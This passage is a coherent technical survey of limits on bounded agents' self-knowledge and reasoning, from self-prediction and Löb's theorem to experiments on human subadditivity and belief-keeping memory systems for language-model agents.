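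Breuer (1995) showed a similar result in physics. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, he proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or at random. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* explains that two states of the whole system look the same to an observer if they leave the observer in the same state. Such states must exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. The argument requires only that something else in the system can vary while the observer stays the same, so it doesn't depend on the observer's memory being finite.

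Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He argues that every observer has some definite yes-or-no properties that it can't observe perfectly in itself. An observation of a property is perfect, in his sense, only if it would give the right answer whatever state the system was in. Without this condition, an observer that always answered "yes" would count as perfect whenever "yes" happened to be true.

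These results still allow an agent to be right about its own state in some states. If each of the register's four messages names a different state, the three-bit agent can be right in four of its eight states, but not in all eight.

### Its next action

Suppose a robot at a fork in the road has to predict which way it will turn, and its program then makes it turn the opposite way from its prediction. Its prediction is always wrong, however much memory and time it has. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

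An outside computer can still predict the robot. A machine with b bits of memory that receives no input must either stop or return to an earlier memory state within 2<sup>b</sup> steps. A computer with a little more than 2b bits can therefore always predict what the machine will do, using b bits to simulate it and b bits to count the steps. The robot fails to predict itself only because it has access to its own prediction and acts against it.

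Most agents have no reason to do the opposite of what they predict. An agent that always does what it predicts is right whatever it predicts. Predictions can also be probabilities. Suppose the robot predicts that it will turn left with probability p, then uses a random device to turn left with probability 1 − p. A prediction of 0.5 is then correct. A correct prediction always exists if the robot's probability of turning left changes smoothly with p, which is also why a logical inductor can set prices for sentences about its own prices. But if the robot turns left whenever p is below 0.5 and right otherwise, no value of p is correct.

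Even an agent that doesn't act against its predictions may not have enough computation to make them. It could try to predict its action by simulating itself, but a full simulation has to include the simulation. Suppose the agent must act after a million steps, and simulating one step of a program takes ten. If it starts at once, it can simulate only its first 100,000 steps before it has to act. In those steps, the simulated agent simulates only its own first 10,000, and so on, so none of the simulations reaches the decision.

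Even if an agent could simulate one step of its own computation in each step it runs, it would need at least one more step to use the result, so the simulation would always finish too late. An exact simulation also needs room for the agent's entire memory and the program that runs the simulation.

Although this rules out simulating the whole run step by step, the robot can still predict some of its actions. If the last line of its program is "turn left, whatever the earlier results", the robot can predict its turn by reading that line.

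### What a compressed self-model can do

An agent can avoid many of these limits by modelling itself only partly or roughly. A delivery robot could record that it misreads one address in fifty, and use this to decide when to check an address again. This takes a few bytes and requires no simulation. The robot could also run its route planner in advance to predict which road the planner will recommend. This prediction leaves out the part of the program that makes it, so the robot doesn't have to simulate its own simulation. But if the robot overrules the planner because of the prediction, it has predicted only what it would otherwise have done.

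Regular behaviour is easier to compress. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) measures compressibility with a standard quantity, algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a sequence x, given some information y, is the length of the shortest program that produces x from y and then stops. If a robot alternates between left and right for a million turns, a very short program can produce the sequence. If it chose each turn by tossing a coin, the shortest program would almost certainly be about a million bits long.

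Algorithmic complexity measures the length of a program but not its running time, so a self-model might be short enough to store and still take too long to use. No general method can compute algorithmic complexity, so an agent can't always tell whether it has the shortest possible description of its own behaviour.

*The World Is Bigger!* uses the measure in a model where the environment is a computation that can run any algorithm, and the agent is one of the computations running inside it. In the usual picture, the agent is separate from the world it acts on.

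### Agents smaller than their world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei stands outside his environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels, like someone playing a video game. Emmy lives inside hers. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same kind of parts, so she can't hold a complete model of it. The environment may also contain copies of her, which makes it hard to say exactly where her inputs and outputs are.

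Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and argue that dualistic assumptions appear throughout the best current theories of rational agency. They divide the problems Emmy faces into four questions: how she should make decisions, how she can model a world that contains her, how she can safely delegate to a later version of herself, and how she can keep her parts working towards her goals.

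Their main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment in a very large class, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the best expected result. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that predict their own actions, explains a problem that arises when AIXI is part of its environment. AIXI considers every environment that is lower semicomputable, which means roughly that a program can approximate its probabilities from below, though there may be no way to tell how close the approximation is. But AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable, so if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment may lie outside the class that AIXI considers.

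This shows that the usual guarantees no longer apply to AIXI in such a world, not that AIXI would do badly there. The argument assumes an agent with unlimited time and memory, but agents with limited memory can have a similar problem. If an agent considers only worlds that it could simulate in its own memory, it will not consider a world that contains both itself and much else.

### Deciding how much to think

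An agent also needs a model of its own reasoning to decide how much to think. Suppose it can take either $100 or a prize worth $200 if a certain 500-digit number is composite and nothing if the number is prime. The better choice depends on whether the number is prime, which the agent may not know.

The agent could choose at once or use a calculator. But it may not know whether its calculator can handle a number that long, so it has to choose a method. It might buy a book of algorithms, but it would have to decide whether the book is worth buying. Each way of making a decision seems to require another decision about how to make it.

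Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to show that this regress doesn't undermine theories of limited rationality. He begins with Savage's worry about the effort that thinking takes. Economists often assume that a limited agent chooses the best decision procedure, but this seems inconsistent, because an agent that can't find the best action presumably can't find the best procedure either.

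Lipman's solution separates the agent's decision from the theorist's description of it. The theorist lists the agent's possible actions and everything the agent is unsure of about them, then adds every procedure the agent could use to reduce that uncertainty, then the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. Lipman proves that this process eventually produces a list containing every option the agent could use to reduce its uncertainty, along with the agent's uncertainty about each option. The agent then takes the option that looks best to it, without going through the levels itself.

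The proof may need levels beyond the ordinary sequence of 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, an agent could use a procedure that investigates a question from level 1, then one from level 2, then one from level 3, without end. This procedure doesn't belong to any finite level, so the theorist has to add it after all of them and continue from there. The ordinary sequence is enough if the number of steps is limited and each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels. An agent with a small memory and a deadline would normally meet these conditions.

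Lipman also has to restrict the computations the agent can perform. Suppose the agent is uncertain among three possible states. There are 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, ways to assign "yes" or "no" to each state. If each of these were an available computation, the agent would have at least eight procedures to be uncertain about, and three states could not represent that uncertainty. Adding states only widens the gap, and even infinitely many would be too few. As with the register, the description is too small for what it has to describe. Lipman adds that, even with the restriction, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

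Lipman's result answers a charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help an agent decide how long to think. The proof establishes that a complete description exists, but not how to construct it or how the agent's impressions of its options depend on the facts. The assumption that an agent takes whatever looks best to it can fit almost any choice, as can freely chosen computational costs. He acknowledges that the theory needs further assumptions to make predictions.

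The regress takes another form in theories that count computation against the agent. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that if the computation used to evaluate possible policies counts against the agent, so should the search that balances the policies' value against that computation. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by comparing whole programs, counting any time a program spends choosing what to compute.

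### How hard is it to allocate thinking time?

Metareasoning is reasoning about how to use one's own reasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) showed that it can be as hard as the problems it is meant to help solve, even without a regress of reasoning about metareasoning.

In one example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to plan routes for delivery trucks in three cities. It knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it does better to drop both of those cities and spend all its time on the third, which saves 4 units.

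This allocation problem is NP-complete. It becomes easy if each extra hour on a city always saves less than the hour before, but Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often have a setup phase in which nothing improves. The problem is also easy when the budget is a small number of steps. A computer could find the best division of 300 whole minutes among three cities with fewer than 150,000 comparisons by working out the best plan for one city, then two, then three.

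In the next example, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not at all. Not digging is worth 1, and digging without success is worth nothing.

| Site | Value if found | Chance it is there | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 | 1 in 8 | 2 |
| Silver | 3 | 1 in 2 | 3 |
| Copper | 2 | 1 in 2 | 2 |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times in 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since only gold would be better. If it doesn't, it should test for copper. This plan raises the robot's expected payoff from 1.5 to about 2.28. With many sites, just choosing which one to test first is NP-hard, even if each site has at most one test with two possible results.

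Their last example is a robot at the edge of a gap, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth nothing. The wrong move destroys the robot, so it should act only if it is certain. It can run these tests:

| Test | "Yes" is possible for | "No" is possible for |
|---|---|---|
| Am I inside a building? | staircase | all three |
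| Can I hear a dropped object land? | staircase, hole | hole, canyon |
| Can I walk around the gap? | staircase, hole | all three |

When both answers are possible, they are equally likely. If the robot has time for only one test, it should ask whether it is inside a building, because no other test can make it certain. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object. After a "yes" it should ask about the building, and after a "no" it should try to walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12 on average, while starting with either other test is worth at most 1/3.

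So the best first test depends on how many more the robot can run. In general, this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe such problems can be much harder than NP-complete ones.

Conitzer and Sandholm don't intend these results as an argument against metareasoning, because the results concern the worst case and a good approximation may be enough. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) identifies a large class of planning problems where metareasoning takes only polynomial time. But the extra computation is still significant, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which starts the regress again. The result also assumes that the agent knows in advance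 how its planner will progress, so the paper recommends approximate methods. An agent can stop the regress with a fixed rule, such as spending at most a tenth of its time deciding what to think about.

### Can an agent trust its own proofs?

An agent that deletes a long proof to save memory might keep only a note that it has proved the result. A proof that whatever the agent proves is true would justify using the note. But Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that no consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove this about itself.

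By Löb's theorem, if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every P could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and so it could prove that 0 = 1.

The proof assumes that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P". It uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P". S can refer to itself through a trick like the one behind quines.

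1. If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of P.
2. The system can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it can prove "if S is provable, then P is provable".
3. Together with the assumption about P, this gives "if S is provable, then P".
4. But that is S, so the system has proved S. By step 1, it can also prove P.

An agent can still check any particular proof, and it can rely on its old notes, as mathematicians rely on theorems whose proofs they have forgotten. But it can't prove in general that relying on its notes is safe. It could add the assumption that its old proofs are reliable, but the resulting stronger system can't prove that its own proofs are reliable either. The same obstacle arises when an agent wants to prove that it can safely hand over decisions to a later version of itself that reasons in the same way.

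Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but real agents eventually have to stop searching. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed, and uses it to show how such agents can cooperate.

Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's text. Each searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and betrays the other if it doesn't. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. This can be proved from their texts, and it has the form "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem then implies that P is provable. The ordinary theorem doesn't guarantee that the proof is short enough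 for the programs to find, so a version for limited agents is needed.

Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so one extra space in the other program's text could prevent cooperation. Critch describes his method as much more robust, because it doesn't depend on how the other program is written. But an agent with limited resources may still be very slow. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are more than 10<sup>169</sup> texts of 100 characters, so a program couldn't find even a 100-character proof by trying every text.

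Logical inductors have a weaker form of self-trust that avoids Löb's obstacle, because they can assign high credences to claims about their own reasoning without proving them. Garrabrant and his colleagues show that an inductor's present credence in a claim comes to match the average credence it expects to have later. Roughly, its credence in a claim today, conditional on its credence in that claim being above 0.8 next year, should be at least about 0.8. It also becomes confident that no proof up to any given computable length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even when it has no time to check all of those proofs.

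These results hold only in the limit, and only for a reasoner whose memory keeps growing. Nina knew that a sedative would make her forget how a coin had landed, so she had no reason to adopt her later credence. An agent with a fixed memory may often be in the same position, because it may later know less than it does now.

### When the world can alter an agent's memory

An agent's memory is a physical part of the world, so something outside the agent might change it. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring ask whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could detect such a change. In their model, the environment can rewrite an agent's memory of everything it has observed and done.

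An agent that knows its own program can check its memory by working out what it would have done after each recorded observation and comparing this with the recorded action. If the two differ, and the program doesn't choose at random, the record must be false.

But this test can miss careful tampering. Suppose the environment lets the agent act normally for ten steps, deletes the last five from its memory, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats. Every recorded action still follows from the observations recorded before it, so the agent finds nothing wrong. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the agent's memory 100 times, and only about 500 steps remain in it.

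A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but it wouldn't expose every forged history. Orseau and Ring argue that an agent that seeks rewards or correct predictions of its observations can eventually settle into predictable behaviour. The environment can then invent a history of the right length, with all the actions the agent would have taken. They argue that an agent that seeks knowledge is harder to deceive because the environment can't consistently predict its actions. They don't fully prove this, and they note that the environment might be able to transform a real history into a false one without predicting the agent's actions.

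Random choice can also help an agent whose environment can change its memory. Suppose an agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and the environment resets its memory to the same state each time. From the third press on, the agent gets a reward only when it presses the button it didn't choose on the second press. Without a random device, it always makes the same choice from the same memory state, so it never gets a reward. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it gets a reward about half the time.

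In a companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't realise that something outside it could alter its memory or hardware. They propose a measure of intelligence for agents that are computed by their environment, which can modify them and limits the time and space they have for computation. Russell and Subramanian, by contrast, take the machine as given when they define bounded optimality.

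An agent that knows its memory may be false can't be sure what it has done or how long it has been running. Like the absent-minded driver, it may have been in the same memory state several times before. Orseau and Ring suggest that it consider how likely each possible environment is to produce its current memory, and give more weight to those that produce it early. But their formula adds up the probabilities for every environment a program could generate, so an agent with limited memory could at best approximate it.

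## Do people and software agents with limited memory behave as the theory predicts?

If people overlook conflicts because the beliefs involved rarely come to mind together, then getting people to recall those beliefs together should make them more consistent, and occupying their working memory should make them less so. Psychologists have tested both predictions, but some of their studies only compare people whose memories already differ, which makes it hard to establish a cause. Programmers can change a software agent's memory, but they mostly measure how often the agent completes its tasks and seldom measure how consistent its beliefs are.

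### The Socratic effect

In 1960 William McGuire reported an experiment in which students judged how likely various claims were. Some of the claims were two premises and the conclusion they entailed, but he scattered these through a long questionnaire. When the students answered the same questions in a later session, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out a conflict. McGuire called this the Socratic effect, after Socrates' habit of correcting people by asking them questions.

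Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.9 to "every city library opens on Tuesdays", 0.9 to "this is a city library" and 0.5 to "this library opens on Tuesdays". The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, which has a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. To be coherent, she must therefore give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.8. If she raised it to 0.7 in the second session, she would still be incoherent, but less so.

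The effect fits Cherniak's view that people repair conflicts between beliefs only when they hold those beliefs in working memory together. Rosen and Robert Wyer reported further evidence for the effect in 1972. Random errors alone wouldn't produce it, because errors of the same size would leave the same amount of inconsistency in both sessions. But students might answer more carefully the second time.

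McGuire varied what his students had recently thought about, but not how much they could hold in memory. A better test would give some students an unrelated questionnaire in the first session and have others remember a string of digits while answering the original one. If the effect depends on holding related beliefs in working memory at the same time, both groups should show a smaller improvement in consistency.

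### Probabilities that add up to too much

If a doctor knows that a patient has exactly one of four diseases, her credences in the four should add up to 1. When people judge such possibilities one at a time, their answers often add up to more than 1, which psychologists call subadditivity. A bookmaker could exploit someone whose answers do this by selling them a bet on each disease.

One explanation is that people don't think of all the alternatives. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that the judged probability of a hypothesis is the strength of its evidence divided by the total strength of the hypothesis and its alternatives. If the doctor can compare a disease only with the strongest alternatives that come to mind, the total is too small and her answer is too high. With invented strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, she would give these answers:

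| Disease | Compared with all three alternatives | With the strongest two | With the strongest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis (4) | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.571 |
| Asthma (3) | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| Emphysema (2) | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| Pneumonia (1) | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.125 | 1.533 |

On this account, people with a larger working memory should have totals closer to 1. Dougherty and Hunter (2003), in *Probability judgment and subadditivity*, found this correlation in two experiments. In the first, people judged probabilities after a learning task in the laboratory. The correlation remained after Dougherty and Hunter controlled for short-term memory, so it didn't depend only on how many items a person could hold. In the second, people made judgements about populations.

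A correlation with working memory can't rule out other differences between people, since someone with a large working memory may also learn the material better. But Dougherty and Hunter manipulated time in the second experiment, and people's totals rose when they had to answer quickly. They suggest that a time limit cuts short the search for alternatives.

They also found more subadditivity when all the alternatives were rather weak. The comparison rule can explain this, because when one alternative is much stronger than the rest, recalling it alone accounts for most of the competing strength. If all four diseases are equally strong and the doctor compares each with only one other, she gives each a probability of 0.5, for a total of 2 instead of 1.533.

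In *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011) came closer to manipulating working memory. In two experiments, they divided people's attention while they judged probabilities, and subadditivity increased. This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation, because the experimenters decided whose attention to divide.

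In a third experiment, Sprenger and colleagues divided attention earlier, while people were learning the material. These people later gave higher probabilities even though they could then concentrate fully, contrary to the prediction of the model being tested. The number of alternatives people came up with statistically accounted for the whole effect, which suggests that poor learning left them with fewer alternatives to recall. But the experimenters measured that number and did not manipulate it, so this step in the explanation rests on a correlation.

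*Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* reports the same mistake in people's judgements of how often something has happened to them, even when the parts they are asked about don't cover the whole. For example, someone might report four visits to the dentist and three to the optician, but only five to health professionals of any kind. The study varied how specific the questions were and did not manipulate memory, so it can't show whether the extra visits came from better recall or from guessing.

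### Missing alternatives or a small sample?

A person could also be subadditive without forgetting any alternatives. Suppose she estimates a probability by recalling instances and counting how many fit, but misclassifies each instance with probability d. If the true proportion is P, her average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × P + d.

When P is small, she can wrongly count more instances as fitting than she can wrongly leave out, so her estimate is too high on average. When P is above one half, it is too low.

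Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a different reason for the same pattern in 2020, in a theory called the Bayesian sampler. The person imagines or recalls N cases, and S of them fit. Instead of answering S/N, she answers

(S + β) / (N + 2β),

where β (beta) is a positive number that pulls the answer towards one half. If β is 1, this amounts to adding one imaginary case that fits and one that doesn't. The adjustment is sensible with a small sample. Someone who recalls 14 patients, none of whom had pneumonia, would answer 1/16 instead of declaring pneumonia impossible.

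With β = 1 and 14 cases, her average answer is 0.875 × P + 0.0625. This is exactly what she would give if she misclassified one case in 16. It also gives the same total as comparing each disease with two alternatives:

| Disease | True probability | Two alternatives recalled | Bayesian sampler, 14 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.413 |
| Asthma | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| Emphysema | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.238 |
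| Pneumonia | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The effect of a time limit doesn't distinguish between the two theories either. If a person has time to recall only seven cases, the sampler's average total rises to 1.222. The sampler would also produce the correlation with working memory if people with more capacity drew larger samples.

The two explanations make different predictions about likely events. Forgetting alternatives can only raise an event's judged probability, but the sampler lowers any probability above one half. If bronchitis had a true probability of 0.8, the sampler's average answer would be 0.7625. People often underestimate the probability of likely events, which forgetting alternatives can't explain.

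The sampler's average total for n possibilities is 1 + (n − 2) × β/(N + 2β), which depends on how many possibilities there are but not on how likely each one is. Dougherty and Hunter found that the strength of the alternatives also affected the total, which is evidence against the sampler. A defender of the sampler could answer that people draw fewer cases when all the alternatives are weak, but they would need independent evidence for this.

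A direct test would show people the full list of diseases while they judged each one. Their totals should fall towards 1 if they had been forgetting alternatives, but change little if they had been drawing small samples. Even if forgetting was the cause, some excess might remain, since a person may be unable to compare four diseases at once even when she can see them all. Both theories could also be partly right, because someone could recall a small sample and also forget a disease.

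Zhu, Sanborn and Chater describe the sampler as giving up coherence for accuracy. This is true of someone who treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no question. If she knew there were four diseases, she could add one imaginary case of each and answer (S + 1)/(N + 4). If all four answers come from the same sample, they add up to 1, and no disease gets a probability of 0. So the incoherence comes from using the same adjustment for every question, not from the small sample alone.

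The sampler and the misclassification theory make the same average predictions for simple events, so their supporters have looked at conditional questions, such as how likely a cough is if the patient smokes. In experiments by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, the sampler fitted people's average answers to such questions better. Which theory better fitted the spread of individual answers was less clear, because the result depended on how large a sample the researchers assumed people drew.

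### Forecasts from an imprecise memory

Rava Azeredo da Silveira, Yeji Sung and Michael Woodford (2024) model a person who forecasts a quantity that varies over time, such as a price, and has to rely on her memory for past values. More precise memories require more resources, so she keeps an imprecise summary. It is the best summary she can have for the resources it requires, but her forecasts are still biased.

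To see why in a simplified case, suppose she is estimating a fixed average from noisy values, and her memory of the past is never worth more than four observations. Each new value then makes up one fifth of her estimate. If the latest value is 10 points higher than she expected, her forecast rises by 2. With a perfect memory of 99 earlier values, it would rise by only 0.1. She therefore overreacts to new values, and her errors don't shrink toward zero however many she sees.

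The theory fits overreaction that other researchers had already found in laboratory forecasts and in surveys, but it was not tested by changing how much people could remember. An experiment could show some forecasters all the earlier values and hide them from others. If imprecise memory causes overreaction, those who see the values should overreact less.

Wilson's agent, which has a few memory states and must eventually act, can give too much weight to early evidence, so overreaction to recent news is also not a general sign of a small memory. Researchers testing for a memory limit therefore have to say how the memory works before they look at the results.

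### Inferring how someone forgets

An observer could also try to infer how someone's memory works from what she does. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a computer user who forgets but otherwise acts sensibly on what she remembers. At every moment she works out her beliefs afresh from the evidence she still remembers. This is one of the options open to Nina, whose sedative made her forget a coin toss.

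The example is a T-shaped maze. The user starts in a corridor and can look into a room that contains an object, such as a ball. She should then walk to the end of the maze that has a matching object. At each step, she forgets each sighting in her memory with probability θ.

At θ = 0, the simulated user looks once and walks straight to the correct end. At 0.4, she stays to look several times. At 0.7, she sometimes sets off, forgets what she saw and goes back to check. At 1, she guesses without looking.

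Looking more than once is sensible even though it takes extra time. At θ = 0.4, the probability that she still remembers a single sighting after three steps is 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.22. If she looks on three consecutive steps, the probability that she remembers at least one of the sightings three steps after the last look is about 0.37. An observer who didn't know about her limited memory might mistake the extra looks for indecision.

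Zhu and colleagues then wrote a program that estimates θ from the user's actions. After 100 steps, its estimate was off by less than 0.01 on average. They also trained an assistant whose help carried a penalty. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told very forgetful users which way to go, because they would immediately forget a reminder.

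All of these results come from simulations with no human participants. The program that estimated θ was given the layout of the maze and the form of the forgetting, so it had to infer only the rate. With real people, it would also have to infer how they forget. Even in the simulation, it was slow to distinguish a θ of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because users with these two values often act the same way.

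### Software that keeps rival beliefs

Researchers can change a software agent's memory and leave everything else the same. Most recent experiments use agents built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so programmers attach an outside store of notes and copy the relevant ones into the model's input. The store resembles long-term memory, and the input resembles working memory.

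BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues published in 2021, was an early system of this kind. It stores a language model's yes-or-no answers to simple questions, each with a weight, and uses rules that link the answers. Suppose the model answers yes to "Is a swallow a bird?" with a weight of 0.9, and yes to "Is a swallow a fish?" with a weight of 0.6. Given the rule that no bird is a fish, the system keeps the first answer and changes the second to no. It also includes relevant stored answers when it asks the model a new question.

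Kassner and her colleagues reported that the model's answers became more consistent and more accurate. The method required extra computation to ask the additional questions and to run a program that looked for the set of reversals with the lowest total penalty. That search is a version of the satisfiability problem, so it can be slow. BeliefBank also needed the rules in advance, and an agent in an unfamiliar setting wouldn't have them.

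A system that stores only one answer may settle on it too early. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. If the agent records "the service has failed", it stops using the service and never learns that the fault was temporary. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both "failed" and "temporarily limiting requests", each with a score.

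When new evidence of strength e supports a conclusion with score p, the score becomes

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − e),

up to a maximum of 0.99. A score of 0.7 and new evidence of strength 0.5 give 0.85. If the evidence supports a rival conclusion instead, the old score drops to 0.25, whatever it was before.

These scores aren't coherent credences. A new conclusion enters the memory with a score between 0.7 and 0.9, so two conclusions that can't both be true might have scores of 0.9 and 0.25, which add up to more than 1. Liao and colleagues say they use the scores for ranking, not as calibrated probabilities. The rule also heavily favours recent evidence, since one contrary report can undo the effect of fifty earlier ones.

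ALFWorld simulates household tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it on a table, which an agent carries out by typing commands. Across 274 of these tasks, agents using BeliefMem had an average success rate of 59.9 per cent, compared with 54.0 per cent for the best rival memory system and 22.4 per cent for an agent with no memory. In a test on long conversations, BeliefMem's answers matched the wording of the correct answers slightly better than the best rival's answers did, with scores of 42.4 and 41.0 out of 100.

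The lead on household tasks is less secure than it looks. It amounts to 164 completed tasks against 148, and it depends on how many past episodes the agent had stored:

| Past episodes in memory | BeliefMem's average success (%) |
|---|---|
| 500 | 50.4 |
| 1,000 | 52.5 |
| 1,500 | 59.9 |
| 2,000 | 53.3 |
| 2,500 | 54.7 |
| 3,000 | 58.7 |

At three of the six sizes, BeliefMem scored below the 54.0 per cent that its rival achieved with 3,000 episodes. No obvious theory of memory predicts that success would rise, fall and rise again, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

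Liao and colleagues also tested a version that kept only the highest-scoring conclusion on each subject, and its success rate fell to 28.7 per cent. When the agent kept all the conclusions but couldn't see their scores, the rate was 51.8 per cent. This suggests that keeping the alternatives matters more than knowing how likely they are. But the best rival also stored single conclusions and reached 54.0 per cent, so keeping only one can't generally be as harmful as it was in this test.

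BeliefMem has to store every live conclusion and can keep old versions of each. It shows the language model at most four conclusions per subject, and in the conversation test it used less text per answer than competing systems. On the household tasks it took about two more steps per completed task than the best rival. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that writing and merging beliefs takes more computation than in simpler systems, but they give no figure.

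### Paying to recheck old facts

A stored belief can become false without conflicting with any other. If an agent believes that the north path is open, but the path has since closed, its beliefs may still be consistent. The agent can find the mistake only by going to look, which takes time away from its work.

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, treat this as a question of whether a check is worth the effort, as in the shop's decision about comparing its two stock lists. Their system, also called ERRAND, estimates the probability q that each stored fact is out of date. Between checks, this estimate drifts towards a long-run value. Suppose a path closes or reopens with a probability of about 0.001 per step. If the agent has just seen it open, q is 0, and after 500 steps without news q is about 0.32.

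The value of a check is the smaller of two numbers:

q × (the loss from using a false fact) and (1 − q) × (the gain from using a true one).

If the loss and the gain are both 10, a check is worth 0.5 when q is 0.05, 5 when q is 0.5, and 0.5 again when q is 0.95. A check is worth little at either extreme because the agent can use a nearly certain fact, or stop using one that is almost certainly false, without checking. ERRAND also takes into account how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer will stay useful. It then checks only if the value per action exceeds a threshold that rises when the budget is tight. If the agent passes a place on its way to something else, it updates its beliefs without using extra actions.

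Wu and colleagues gave a small language model 26 stored facts and ran it for 2,000 steps in a scripted world where paths closed and prices changed without notice. An agent that never rechecked its facts succeeded on 85.8 per cent of the relevant steps while the facts were true, and on 6.3 per cent after they had changed. In the next table, agents could make at most 12 checks per 100 steps. The first column of results covers all steps where a check could have mattered, and the second covers only those where the agent used stored knowledge.

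| How the agent chooses what to check | Success on all relevant steps (%) | Success when using stored knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Random checks | 60.8 | 55.4 |
| Regular checks | 61.4 | 56.3 |
| Checks at the first doubt | 61.9 | 56.0 |
| ERRAND | 71.9 | 57.8 |

ERRAND's lead is ten points on the first measure but less than two on the second. With twice the budget, it did no better on the second measure than checking at the first doubt. Its advantage seems to come more from avoiding false facts than from succeeding more often when it uses what it has stored.

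The overhead was modest. With no limit on checking, ERRAND spent 11 per cent of its steps on it. The agent that checked at the first doubt spent 70.7 per cent and still did worse than ERRAND with its limit. ERRAND also called the language model 1.10 times per step instead of 1.40, because it had fewer failures to recover from. Its own calculations took about 40 milliseconds per step, slightly longer than those of the other methods.

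These results fit the theories that take computation into account, under which an agent should look for a mistake only when finding it is worth the effort. But the scripted world suited the method, because most stored items depended on a single fact that was easy to check on arrival, and facts changed roughly as the formula for q assumes. The method also led by only about two points with a smaller language model.

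### Auditing a record of beliefs

In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test consistency more directly. Their system, PoS, keeps a written record of what the agent believes about the world, along with lists of what it still has to find out and do. After each action, the agent drafts an update, and a second call to the language model checks whether the new entries contradict each other or the evidence, for example by recording that a microwave is both open and closed. The agent then revises its draft.

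PoS also monitors whether the agent is making progress, because an agent with a consistent record can still open the same drawer over and over. When PoS detects this, it rules out the action that isn't working or prompts the agent to look for a different kind of evidence.

One of the tests asks an agent to diagnose faults in 103 cases of failing online software. Luo and colleagues counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, to measure the cost:

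| Agent | Correct diagnoses out of 103 | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Reads its full history | 25 | 356,000 |
| PoS without the consistency audit | 32 | 1,159,000 |
| PoS without the progress monitor | 35 | 1,634,000 |
| Full PoS | 40 | 1,800,000 |

PoS raised accuracy from 24.3 to 38.8 per cent and used about five times as many tokens. The audit accounted for eight of the correct diagnoses and used about 640,000 tokens per case. Luo and colleagues did not give the simpler agent a matching budget, so we don't know how well it would have done with five attempts at each case and a vote on the answer.

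Removing the audit made results worse in all twelve combinations of four tests and three language models, but the size of the loss varied widely. On ALFWorld, success fell from 88.8 to 73.9 per cent with the weakest model, while on a medical diagnosis test it never fell by more than 0.7 points. The world changes at every step of an ALFWorld task, so an old entry has more chances to conflict with a new one.

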